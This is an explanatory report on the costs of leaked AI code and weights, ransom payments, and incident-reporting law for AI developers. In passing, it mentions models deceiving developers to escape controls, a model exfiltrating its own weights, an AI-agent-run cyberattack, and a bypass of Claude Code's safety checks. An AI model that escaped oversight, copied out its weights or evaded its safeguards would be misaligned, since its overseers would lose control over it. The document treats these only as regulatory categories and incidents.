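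A developer can ask what it would have done if the same information had arrived in an ordinary email with no threat. If it would have acted, it should act, publish its reasons, and warn the people whose data the thief holds, because the data may still leak. This gives an extortionist some encouragement, but much less than conceding to a demand the developer thinks is wrong. The test is least reliable for demands about values, such as whether to serve military customers, because executives under pressure may persuade themselves that they were already about to change their minds. Someone outside the negotiation, such as a board committee, is better placed to decide.

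Developers can also reduce the number of people who make threats. Katie Moussouris, who has spent decades building legal, paid ways to report security flaws, told Kapko that the Grand Theft Auto leaks show the alternative to such programs. An equivalent channel at an AI developer would let employees and outsiders report a dangerous model to someone with the power to delay it. This would not stop a hostile state and would do little to stop teenagers who want an audience, but it would give a worried employee a better option than stealing files.

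## How much leaks of source code and weights have hurt companies

The earlier calculations about paying an extortionist assumed the victim would lose $10 million if its files became public. That figure was invented, but hackers, insiders and careless engineers have leaked enough source code over the past two decades to check it against real cases.

After a leak, a company has to pay for an investigation and repairs. It may also release a product late, rivals may use what they learn, and attackers may find flaws in the code. Paying the thief doesn't spare the company the cost of the investigation or a delay caused by the break-in itself.

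| Leak | What got out | Cost or delay on record | What outsiders did with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valve, 2003 | Code of the unfinished game Half-Life 2 | At least four months, according to its publisher | Players shared an unfinished version |
| CD Projekt, 2021 | Code of The Witcher 3 and Cyberpunk 2077 | About a month for one update | Hobbyists built a working Witcher 3 |
| Twitch, 2021 | Much of the site's code, streamers' pay | No figure published | Fans and reporters publicised the pay |
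| Rockstar, 2022 | Footage of Grand Theft Auto VI, older code | $5 million and thousands of staff hours | Copies of Grand Theft Auto V's code spread |
| Yandex, 2023 | About 45 GB of code | No figure published | Marketers studied its search rankings |
| Insomniac, 2023 | 1.67 TB, including unfinished games | No figure published | Fans made a PC version of Spider-Man 2 |
| Anthropic, 2026 | About 512,000 lines of Claude Code | No figure published | Programmers rewrote it in other languages |

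There is no public evidence that a rival took customers from any of these companies by using its code.

### Response costs and delays

The best-documented cost is from the hack of the game developer Rockstar in September 2022. Arion Kurtaj, the Lapsus$ member, broke in while on bail over the attacks on Nvidia and BT. Rockstar told the court that recovery had cost $5 million and thousands of hours of staff time, according to TechSpot's *18-year-old hacker behind GTA VI leak sentenced to life in secure hospital*. Even 10,000 hours at $100 each would add only $1 million. Rockstar's owner, Take-Two, had revenue of about $5.3 billion that financial year, so the total was roughly 0.1% of revenue. Rockstar had little reason to understate its losses at the sentencing. The defence argued that the hack had done no serious harm, but the judge disagreed.

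Kurtaj's attack on Uber in the same month caused almost $3 million in damage, according to Communications of the ACM's *Autistic Teen/Elite Cybercriminal Sentenced to Life in a Secure Hospital*. The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) cites press reports that the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures cost $41 million, but that attack also erased computers.

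Delays are harder to attribute to a leak. Valve had promised Half-Life 2 for September 30, 2003 and had already missed that date when the game's code appeared online in early October. Its publisher, Vivendi, said the theft would force Valve to rewrite parts of the game and postpone it by at least four months. The game came out in November 2004, more than 13 months late, but the theft probably explains only part of the delay, because the leaked files showed that the game was far from finished. Press accounts put its development cost at about $40 million over more than five years, or roughly $0.6 million a month, so four extra months would have cost about $2.5 million, plus the cost of delayed sales. The game went on to sell millions of copies.

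In February 2021, attackers stole source code from CD Projekt, a Polish game studio, and encrypted some of its computers. The company refused to pay. It postponed an update to Cyberpunk 2077 by about a month, blaming both the attack and the size of the update. The thieves put the code up for auction, with a reported opening price of $1 million, and then said a buyer had made a satisfactory offer. Nobody has confirmed a sale, and the code was circulating for free by June.

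In December 2023, the Rhysida gang demanded 50 bitcoins, then worth about $2 million, from Insomniac, a studio owned by Sony. When the deadline passed, the gang published more than 1.3 million files, including an early version of a game about the Marvel character Wolverine. A leaked schedule placed that game in 2026, and in 2025 Sony announced it for autumn 2026, so the leak doesn't seem to have delayed it. Rockstar predicted that its own leak would have no long-term effect on its projects. Take-Two later postponed Grand Theft Auto VI twice, but said the developers needed more time to polish it.

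### What rivals did with the code

A lawful competitor has good reasons to avoid stolen code. If its engineers read the code, the owner could later sue over anything similar in its product. The code may also be of little use without the systems, data and staff around it. The anonymous person who published Twitch's code in October 2021 wanted to encourage competition in video streaming, but a new streaming site would also have needed Twitch's streamers and viewers. The leaked records of payments to streamers were probably more useful to a rival than the code.

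Yandex, the Russian search company, said that nobody had hacked it and that the leaked files came from an internal code repository. The press blamed a former employee. The files listed 1,922 factors that could affect search rankings, many of them marked as out of date, and marketers studied the list for ways to move their clients' pages up. Their efforts could make search results worse without helping a rival search engine. Yandex's review found code that broke its internal rules, and the company apologised.

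At the end of March 2026, Anthropic exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming agent, by publishing an update with a debugging file that let anyone turn the scrambled program back into readable code. According to Nolan (2026), the company had accidentally made nearly 3,000 other files public days earlier, including one that described an unreleased model. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that the Claude Code leak was the second of its kind in just over a year and revealed unreleased features and internal data on model performance.

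Anthropic removed the package, but programmers had already made more than 40,000 copies, according to *Inside Claude Code*. The company sent more than 8,000 copyright takedown requests, and some programmers translated the code into other languages to get around them. VentureBeat (2026) called the leak "a strategic hemorrhage of intellectual property", and CPO Magazine wrote that Anthropic had probably suffered serious damage.

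Anthropic's sales since then don't support those predictions. VentureBeat put its revenue at an annual rate of $19 billion in March. The third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion given earlier works out to an annual rate of $68 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that growth slowed in that quarter, but nothing connects the slowdown to the leak. Revenue might still have grown faster without it.

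The Claude Code leak could do only limited damage. OpenAI and Google had already published the code of their own command-line agents, so the leak mostly put Anthropic in the same position as these competitors. Claude Code also does little without a language model, and anyone who ran a copy with Claude still had to pay Anthropic.

Code theft has done far more damage when a company took the code for its own use. American Superconductor (AMSC) sold control systems to Sinovel, a Chinese wind turbine maker that was by far its largest customer. In 2011 Sinovel recruited an AMSC engineer to hand over the control software, then stopped paying for AMSC's products. The US Justice Department said AMSC lost more than $1 billion in shareholder value and almost 700 jobs, over half its workforce. A jury convicted Sinovel in 2018, and it agreed to pay AMSC $57.5 million.

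Much of AMSC's loss came from depending on one customer. But the case differs from those in the table mainly in who had the code. Sinovel already made the turbines, knew how to use the software and expected no effective lawsuit at home. Many people who see published code can't or won't use it, while a thief like Sinovel wants it for a specific purpose.

### New security holes

Anyone can search published code for flaws, and attackers may find one before the owner does. Soon after the Claude Code leak, the security company Adversa AI found that commands with more than 50 parts could bypass the program's safety checks. That finding may have made users safer by letting Anthropic fix the flaw. Criminals also offered password-stealing malware disguised as copies of the leaked code, which harmed the people who downloaded it more than it harmed Anthropic.

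The theft from F5, an American company whose equipment directs and protects internet traffic, was more serious. F5 discovered in August 2025 that state-sponsored hackers had been inside its network for a long time, and announced it on October 15. Bloomberg Government's *US Warns of ‘Catastrophic’ Hacks After Cyber Firm F5 Breach* (2025) reports that the hackers took part of the source code for F5's main product, along with details of flaws that F5 was still fixing. Those details showed the hackers weaknesses in equipment that other companies and governments relied on. F5 said at the time that it knew of no attacks using the undisclosed flaws.

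F5's shares fell 10.7% the next day, according to Glancy Law, a firm that represents investors. F5 had about 57 million shares, so its market value fell by roughly $2 billion. The company then forecast revenue growth of 0% to 4% for the financial year to September 2026, while analysts had expected about 9%, according to Cybersecurity Dive. F5 (2025) had reported annual revenue of $3.1 billion, so the middle of its forecast was about $217 million below the analysts' figure.

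The forecast was too pessimistic for at least one quarter. F5 (2026) reported that revenue in the three months to June was 11% higher than a year earlier. Some customers may have bought new equipment sooner because of the breach, and sales might have been even higher without it. The breach also burdened customers, who worked long hours to upgrade their machines, as the chief executive acknowledged.

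An AI developer's leaked code could create similar risks for its customers if it contained passwords or the rules that limit what an agent may do. The risk can also outlast interest in the code, as it did with Nvidia's leaked signing certificates.

### What share prices show

Economists often estimate the cost of a breach from the victim's share price, a method called an event study. They compare the share's return on each day with the return they would expect from the wider market, and add up the differences:

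abnormal return = share's return − expected return.

If a share falls 3% on a day when the market's fall would explain a drop of 1%, the abnormal return is −2%. Researchers add up the abnormal returns for several days around the announcement and average the totals across many companies. The result includes every cost investors expect, even those that never appear in company accounts.

The Council of Economic Advisers examined 290 cyberattacks and breaches at 186 companies between January 2000 and January 2017. Shares fell by an average of 0.8% in the seven days after the news. The average loss was $498 million, but the median was $15 million, so a few large losses account for most of the total.

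In *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues studied 167 incidents at 73 North American companies between 2012 and 2022 and found that share prices fell by about 0.9% on average over three days. The fall was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for shares moving together and becoming more volatile around an incident. Data breaches still had a significant effect, estimated at −1.3%, but ransomware did not.

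Breaches of customers' personal data have a clearer cost. *Economic and Financial Consequences of Corporate Cyberattacks* (2018), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports an average loss of 1.1% of market value and a drop of 3.2 percentage points in annual sales growth. Ford (2021) collected 45 disclosures by listed European companies from 2017 to 2019 and found one insolvency and some evidence that share prices fell.

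None of these studies isolates leaked source code. The Council of Economic Advisers came closest with its category for espionage and theft of intellectual property. Victims in that category lost an average of 6.32% of their value, the largest fall of any type, compared with 0.56% for breaches of personal data. But the category had only five cases, and one fall of 25% and four of about 1.7% would give the same average. Maréchal and colleagues found a small effect for software breaches that was not significant, but a software breach is not the same as a theft of code. Booker (2024) found significant price movements among ten well-known victims, including Nvidia, but a sample chosen for notable incidents is weak evidence about typical ones.

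Share prices are also too crude a measure to show the harm from most leaks. Take-Two was worth about $20 billion when hackers stole files from its subsidiary Rockstar, so the $5 million recovery cost was 0.025% of its value. Shares like Take-Two's commonly move by 2% in a day for unrelated reasons. Sony's shares rose during the attack on its film studio. Share prices also can't measure harm to private companies, such as Anthropic at the time of the Claude Code leak.

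### What followed when weights leaked

Meta released its first LLaMA models to approved researchers in February 2023, in sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. About a week later, someone leaked the weights on a file-sharing network, where anyone could download them. On March 10, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program that could run the smaller models on a laptop. A few days later, Stanford researchers released Alpaca, which they had made by fine-tuning the smallest model to follow instructions, at a cost of less than $600. Hobbyists who copied this approach often relied on the leaked weights, though the Stanford researchers didn't need them.

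Meta wasn't selling LLaMA, so it had no model revenue to lose. In May, a Google engineer argued in a leaked memo that Meta was the clear winner, because programmers around the world were improving its technology for free. In June, two American senators wrote to Meta to warn that criminals could use LLaMA for fraud, malware and harassment. In July, Meta published the weights of LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, and allowed most businesses to use them. After that, nobody could easily tell which uses depended on the LLaMA leak.

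The Mistral leak also involved a model that its owner could do without. On January 28, 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model called "miqu" to the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Three days later, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an early-access customer's employee had leaked an old model, which Mistral had built by retraining Llama 2. The files held a compressed version of the weights, but hobbyists converted them back to a standard format and combined them with other models. Mensch did not demand that the files be removed and jokingly suggested that the uploader credit Mistral. The company released a stronger model in February and raised about €600 million in June.

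Outsiders made more commercial use of NovelAI's stolen image generator. Hobbyists are widely believed to have mixed its weights into popular free models for drawing anime, which compete directly with the company's product. NovelAI kept operating and has published no estimate of lost sales.

As RAND noted, running a model takes little beyond its weights and some computers, so these leaks were useful within days. The example model's 4 TB of weights would fit in the memory of 21 chips with 192 GB each, and 32 chips would leave room for working data. Renting 32 chips at the earlier price of $5.45 an hour each would cost about $174 an hour, or $1.5 million a year, less than 1% of the cost of the training run. A copy compressed to 1.1 TB would fit on a single machine with eight such chips.

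Someone who downloaded Twitch's code would still have had to build data centres, connect the code to databases and attract an audience. Someone who stole training code would likewise have to pay for the training run. The small losses in the LLaMA and Mistral cases don't show how much a company would lose if the weights of a frontier model it was selling leaked. A company in a country with weak enforcement could offer the same model without paying to train it, and charge only a little more than the cost of the chips. Leaked weights can also reveal some of the methods behind them, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out.

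### Why frontier developers could lose more

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues provide the best argument that past cases understate the danger for AI developers. Their report concerns algorithmic insights, the methods and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. A stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, while stolen weights provide only one model. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers people prefer. A rival that had stolen this technique before publication could have made each of its later models much more useful.

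Explaining a method may take far less text than the code that implements it. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all large language models, rests on an idea that one researcher could explain to another over the phone. The leak of half a million lines of Claude Code revealed how a product works, but a page of notes on a training method could be worth more. A developer should therefore estimate its loss by what the stolen files reveal rather than by their number.

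The historical rate of progress gives a rough way to value a method. If the computing needed for a given result halves every eight months, a secret method that reduces it to a fraction f is worth a lead of

8 × log₂(1 ÷ f) months.

A method that cuts the computing needed by 30% gives a lead of about four months, and one that halves it gives eight. Theft removes this lead only if the thief can use the method and nobody else would have discovered it sooner. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say some advantages last only weeks, while others might last for years.

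They also stress that a thief needs computing power, data and skilled engineers. They use DeepSeek to show how good methods can make up for weaker hardware, but they cite analysts who put the company's spending on hardware at well over $500 million. A criminal gang couldn't use a stolen method itself, though it could sell the method to someone who could. Rival developers and states would have the most to gain from buying it, but few of them would need to buy from an extortionist if they could hire a researcher or steal the files themselves. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated leaks through people as highly feasible for attackers at every level of skill.

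The report doesn't estimate what any theft would cost, and its argument about methods is plausible but untested. The closest historical evidence is AMSC, whose code went to a company that knew how to use it. Such losses would also be very hard to measure. If a rival using a stolen method had taken 1% of Anthropic's sales in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would have lost $170 million, many times the largest response cost in the game industry, but nobody could have detected that loss in sales that more than tripled in about six months.

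The public record also leaves out many of the worst cases, because competitors and intelligence agencies hide their thefts. The Council of Economic Advisers notes that companies are reluctant to report bad news, and lists the loss of intellectual property among the hardest costs to measure.

The cases still support a low estimate of what a company would lose if an attacker published its ordinary product code. Rockstar's $5 million was mostly the cost of recovering from the break-in, which paying a ransom would not have avoided. The $10 million assumed earlier is therefore probably too high for code like Claude Code's, unless the code contains customers' secrets or unfixed flaws. It could be far too low for an unpublished training method or the weights of a leading model.

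## The law on paying ransoms and reporting attacks

The United States and the United Kingdom do not generally forbid private companies to pay extortionists, but both forbid payments to people under sanctions, so a developer has to check that a ransom payment is lawful before making it. The developer may also have to report the attack and any payment to several governments within days.

### Payments to people under sanctions

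The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) publishes a list of people and groups that Americans may not deal with. It includes the Russian gang Evil Corp and Dmitry Khoroshev, whom American prosecutors accuse of running LockBit. Liability is strict, so a company that pays a ransom to anyone on the list can owe a civil penalty even if it didn't know or have reason to know who would receive the money.

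Victims often can't find out whether their attacker is under sanctions. After the US Treasury sanctioned Evil Corp in 2019, its members kept changing the names of their ransomware. Mandiant reported in 2022 that hackers linked to the gang had switched to LockBit's software, probably to hide who they were. LockBit was not yet under sanctions, so a victim that checked only the name in the ransom note would have found no sanctions against it.

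OFAC's *Updated Advisory on Potential Sanctions Risks for Facilitating Ransomware Payments* (2021) explains that preparation before an attack counts in a payer's favour, including offline backups, a response plan and multi-factor authentication. So does a full report to law enforcement or another relevant agency as soon as possible after discovering the attack, which OFAC treats as a voluntary disclosure of any violation it later finds. According to Inside Privacy's *OFAC Issues Updated Guidance on Ransomware Payments*, the advisory also addresses the banks, insurers and response firms that help victims. A victim can ask OFAC for a licence to pay, but OFAC starts from a presumption of refusal.

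OFAC's enforcement guidelines set a starting penalty that depends on whether the case was egregious and whether the company disclosed it. In 2025 the legal maximum was $377,700 per violation or twice the payment, whichever was larger. For a $1 million ransom, the starting penalties were:

| | Reported promptly | Not reported |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary case | $188,850 | $377,700 |
| Egregious case | $1 million | $2 million |

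For a $22 million ransom, the amount Change Healthcare paid, the ordinary penalties would stay the same, but the egregious ones would rise to $22 million and $44 million. The penalty for an honest mistake would therefore be small compared with a large ransom. A company that ignored signs of a sanctioned recipient would risk a much larger penalty, because OFAC considers recklessness when it decides whether a case is egregious.

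OFAC doesn't seem to have publicly penalised any ransomware victim for paying. But it has ten years to bring a case, and insurers and negotiators could be liable themselves, so nobody may be willing to handle a victim's payment. Sanctions also cover goods and services, so if a sanctioned group demanded a copy of a model's weights instead of money, handing them over would probably be a violation too.

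British sanctions law already forbids such payments, but *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* (Martin, 2026) reports that the authorities opened their first investigation into a suspected breach of cyber sanctions only this year.

### Bans on paying

American states have banned ransom payments only by public bodies, so these laws do not bind AI developers. North Carolina passed the first such law in 2021. It bars state agencies, local governments and public schools from paying the attacker or even communicating with them. Florida's law, which took effect in July 2022, bans payments by state agencies, counties and cities. Ohio's weaker 2025 law lets a local government pay if its elected council passes a resolution explaining why.

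No careful study seems to have compared attacks in these states before and after the bans. The PowerSchool case is some evidence that criminals largely ignore the bans. North Carolina's school districts were among those that received demands in May 2025, although they could not lawfully pay. PowerSchool, a private company, had already paid for the same data, so a ban on payments by schools did not stop a criminal from profiting from their stolen records.

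From 1991, Italian courts froze the assets of kidnapping victims' families to stop them from paying ransoms. Kidnappings fell, but they had been falling since the late 1970s, and some families paid in secret. Secret payments would probably be a bigger problem with ransomware, because a company can hide an attack more easily than a family can hide a missing relative.

On December 3, 2026, the British government confirmed that it would ban ransom payments by public bodies, including hospitals, schools and councils, and by operators of critical national infrastructure. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026) says the measures will go into the forthcoming National Security Bill, so they are not yet law. Medium and large private companies could still pay but would have to report attacks. An earlier government consultation on the plan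 received 273 responses, according to a statement by the security minister, Jarvis (2025).

The ban would not cover most private AI developers, but it might cover one that runs a large British data centre, because Britain has classed data centres as critical national infrastructure since 2024. Martin cites a BBC report that the government will tell organisations if it counts them as critical but won't publish the full list.

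This secrecy matters to the main disagreement about targeted bans, which is whether criminals choose victims according to who can pay. By the earlier estimate, a data thief earns an average of about $22,500 per theft. If a ban stopped one victim in five from paying and the thief couldn't tell which ones, the average would fall to $18,000, which would hardly discourage a thief whose costs are low. If the thief could tell, they would expect no money from the banned organisations and would attack others. A published list would therefore protect the organisations on it better, but it might push more attacks towards private companies, including AI developers.

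Supporters of banning ransom payments argue that criminals who earn less will eventually attack less, and that a ban makes it easier for an executive under pressure to refuse. Each payment also funds attacks on other people, a harm that the victim has little reason to consider. The strongest objection is that some victims have no backups, such as a hospital that can't treat patients until it gets its files back. A blanket ban might also lead companies to pay secretly, so the police would know less than they do now.

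Australia considered banning ransom payments but chose to make victims report them instead. In Westminster Brief's *Cyber Extortion and Ransomware (Reporting) Bill*, a British MP calls that regime successful so far. Reporting can show how often victims pay, which a government would need to know to judge whether a later ban had worked.

### General reporting rules

Several reporting laws apply to companies of many kinds, and some of them cover AI developers without mentioning AI.

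| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline | Does it bind an AI developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US stock-exchange disclosure (Form 8-K, Item 1.05) | The company decides that an incident is material | Four business days | Only if it is publicly traded in the US |
| US critical-infrastructure law (CIRCIA) | Reasonable belief that a covered incident has occurred, or a ransom payment | 72 hours, or 24 hours after paying | Not yet, but it will probably bind many large ones |
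| Australia's Cyber Security Act 2024 | A ransom payment | 72 hours | Yes, if it does business there with turnover above A$3 million |
| EU's NIS2 directive | Awareness of a significant incident | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, final report a month later | Probably, if its hosted service counts as cloud computing |
| EU's data protection law (GDPR) | Awareness of a breach of personal data | 72 hours, unless the risk to people is unlikely | Yes, if it serves people in the EU |
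| UK plan of December 2026 | Discovery of a ransomware attack | 72 hours, and again after 28 days | Not yet law |

The disclosure rule that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023 covers unauthorised events that endanger the "confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of a company's systems or data, including encryption, deletion and theft. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, and paying a ransom doesn't remove the duty to disclose. The company must decide whether an incident is material "without unreasonable delay", so it can't postpone the decision to gain time. The rule applies to Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, and will apply to Anthropic once its planned share listing takes effect.

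The $539 million loss of the example run would be about 0.8% of a year's revenue for Anthropic at its third-quarter rate, and a much smaller share for Alphabet, so either company might conclude that losing one training run was not material. Stolen weights would be harder to call immaterial, since investors might care more about the company's lost lead than about the cost of repairs.

Extortionists can also use disclosure rules against their victims. In November 2023 the ALPHV gang complained to the SEC that MeridianLink, an American software company it had attacked, hadn't disclosed the attack. The rule had not yet taken effect, but a publicly listed developer can expect the same tactic.

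Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, but the duty to report depends on a final rule from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that CISA missed its October 2025 deadline, sent the rule to the White House on October 1, 2026, and was still waiting as of November 10. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA, though other organisations can do so voluntarily.

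The text of the final rule was not public in October, according to *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, a note by the law firm Wiley, so nobody outside government could tell how much CISA had changed the version proposed in 2024. That version would have covered almost any company in a critical sector that was too big to count as a small business. Information technology is one of those sectors, so large AI developers would probably have to comply. A company that paid a ransom would have to report the payment even if the attack was too small to report on its own.

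Australia's duty to report ransom payments has applied since May 30, 2025. It covers a payment or other benefit given to an extortionist, so it could apply to a developer that met a demand for something other than money. A developer that refuses the demand does not have to report the attack under this law.

Each EU country applies NIS2 through its own national law. The directive lists cloud providers and data centres but not AI developers, so a company that sells access to its models over the internet has to work out whether its service counts as cloud computing. It probably does, because the directive's definition is broad. Under more detailed EU rules for cloud providers, an incident is significant if it could cost more than €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower, or if trade secrets leave the company. Unreleased weights would usually be trade secrets. The example cluster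 would lose €500,000 worth of computing in about two hours.

### What California and New York count as an incident

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American law to require reports about frontier models in particular. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces its text. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and it requires them to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The term covers four kinds of event:

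- unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights "that results in death or bodily injury";
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, outside a test, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The law's condition about death or injury excludes most attacks on weights. Encrypting weights modifies them, and an intruder who deletes them has had unauthorised access, whether or not deletion counts as modification, but neither attack normally injures anyone. A thief who copies the weights and threatens to publish them has exfiltrated them, but the law does not require the developer to report this until someone is hurt.

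SB 53 sets a shorter deadline for emergencies, but on a plain reading it has the same gap. If a developer "discovers that a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk" of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority. However, a theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in an injury. A developer could therefore have no clear duty under SB 53 to warn anyone that a gang holds weights that could help someone build a biological weapon. A regulator might read the law more broadly, since an emergency rule that applies only after an injury makes little sense.

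The catastrophic-risk clause doesn't close the gap. It requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident in which a frontier model takes certain specified actions, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Property includes intangible property, so model weights would count. But the example run's total loss of $539 million is below the threshold, and when an ordinary criminal deletes a model, no frontier model carries out the attack. An attack run by an AI agent, like JADEPUFFER's, could come closer to meeting the requirements if the agent used a frontier model and the damage were much greater.

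New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same definition and takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report an incident once they reasonably believe it has occurred, and 24 hours in an emergency. Fines for large developers reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The governor signed the original bill in December 2025 and the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois has also enacted a frontier-AI law that covers incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

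The California and New York laws also require large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer". The phrase covers integrity and confidentiality but doesn't mention backups, so a company could comply fully without keeping a second copy of its weights. Most of RAND's security levels don't mention backups either.

These laws may change. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not apply to a 2026 hack involving OpenAI, which Scott Wiener, the law's author, called a mistake. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026), and in November the state published its next steps towards mandatory standards. SB 53 already requires a yearly review of how it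 defines the models and developers it covers, but that review alone wouldn't change what counts as an incident. New York's regulator has more flexibility because the RAISE Act lets it consider additional reporting requirements.

Congress could also override the state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June that would do so for three years. The privacy group EPIC has opposed every federal attempt to override state AI laws since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

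### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". By default, this category includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay" and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

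The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A developer's lost weights might count as harm to property. But a stored checkpoint is hard to describe as an AI system, and the definition seems written for harm that a working system does to others.

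The code of practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025, is clearer. Companies that sign it promise to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including "(self-)exfiltration of model weights", within five days of learning of them. The "self" covers a model that copies its own weights out. The limit is two days for incidents that disrupt critical infrastructure and ten days for deaths. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, while Meta refused. Companies that haven't signed must still meet the Act's looser deadline.

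The code also mentions cyberattacks in general, so it may cover weights that an intruder encrypted or deleted, but the wording is unclear. Its security commitments address theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release.

The table shows how each definition applies to the three attacks, assuming that nobody is hurt and, for the general rules, that the law covers the developer.

| Rule | Weights encrypted, not copied | Weights deleted | Weights stolen, threat to publish |
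|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No report | No report | No report |
| New York's RAISE Act | No report | No report | No report |
| EU AI Act | Probably no report | Probably no report | Unclear |
| EU code of practice | Perhaps, if serious | Perhaps, if serious | Report within five days |
| US Form 8-K | Report if material | Report if material | Report if material |
| NIS2 | Report if costly or disruptive | Report if costly or disruptive | Report, if the weights are a trade secret |

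Laws written for all companies cover more of these attacks than laws written for AI. The general laws were designed around losses to the victim and its customers, while the AI laws mainly address harm that models do to the public. This division makes sense for deletion, which mostly hurts the developer, but it works poorly for stolen weights, where an early warning could prevent injuries that would already have happened by the time of a later report.

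### An attack discovered on a Friday

Suppose a publicly listed developer in San Francisco sells AI services to European consumers and businesses and has signed the EU code. At 6 p.m. on Friday, January 8, 2027, its engineers find a ransom note. They immediately determine that intruders have encrypted the company's checkpoints, copied a model's weights and taken chat records that contain personal data. Nobody has been hurt. CIRCIA's final rule would almost certainly not be in force by then.

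| When | Notice | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| Friday night | Voluntary report of the attack | FBI |
| Saturday, January 9, 6 p.m. | NIS2 early warning | National cybersecurity authority in the EU |
| As soon as possible, ideally over the weekend | Breach of personal data held for business customers | Those customers |
| Monday, January 11, 6 p.m. | GDPR notice and fuller NIS2 notification | Data protection and cybersecurity authorities |
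| Wednesday, January 13 | Theft of model weights, under the code | EU AI Office |
| Friday, January 15 | Form 8-K, if executives decide on Monday that the attack is material | SEC and the public |
| February 7 | Notice to Californians whose data the intruders took, if state breach law covers that kind of data | Those people |
| February 11 | NIS2 final report | National cybersecurity authority |

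Most of the EU deadlines run through the weekend, while the American disclosure rule counts business days. Because of the time difference, the early warning falls due at 3 a.m. on Sunday in Brussels, and the 72-hour notices at 3 a.m. on Tuesday. An EU regulation on counting time may allow a little longer when a deadline spans a weekend, but the developer shouldn't rely on it. If the developer has no EU office, it may also have to notify a data protection authority in every country where affected people live. The Commission proposed in November 2025 to extend the GDPR deadline to 96 hours, but 72 is the safer assumption.

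The FBI report comes first, even though no law requires it. If the developer later pays and the recipient turns out to be under sanctions, that report can count as voluntary disclosure. The FBI also handles requests to delay the Form 8-K. The attorney general can allow an initial delay of up to 30 days if publication would seriously threaten national security or public safety. A developer might well argue this if the stolen model could help with weapons. The developer should ask for a delay as soon as it judges the attack material, because the four-business-day filing deadline keeps running while it waits for an answer.

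If the developer paid at noon on Tuesday, January 12, and did enough business in Australia, it would have to report the payment there by noon on Friday. Under CIRCIA, once the rule applies, a report would be due by noon on Wednesday.

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would require an incident report at any point on this calendar. But if someone were injured in March with the help of the stolen model, the developer would have 72 hours to report to New York and 15 days to report to California. If more people were in imminent danger, it would have 24 hours to alert an authority.
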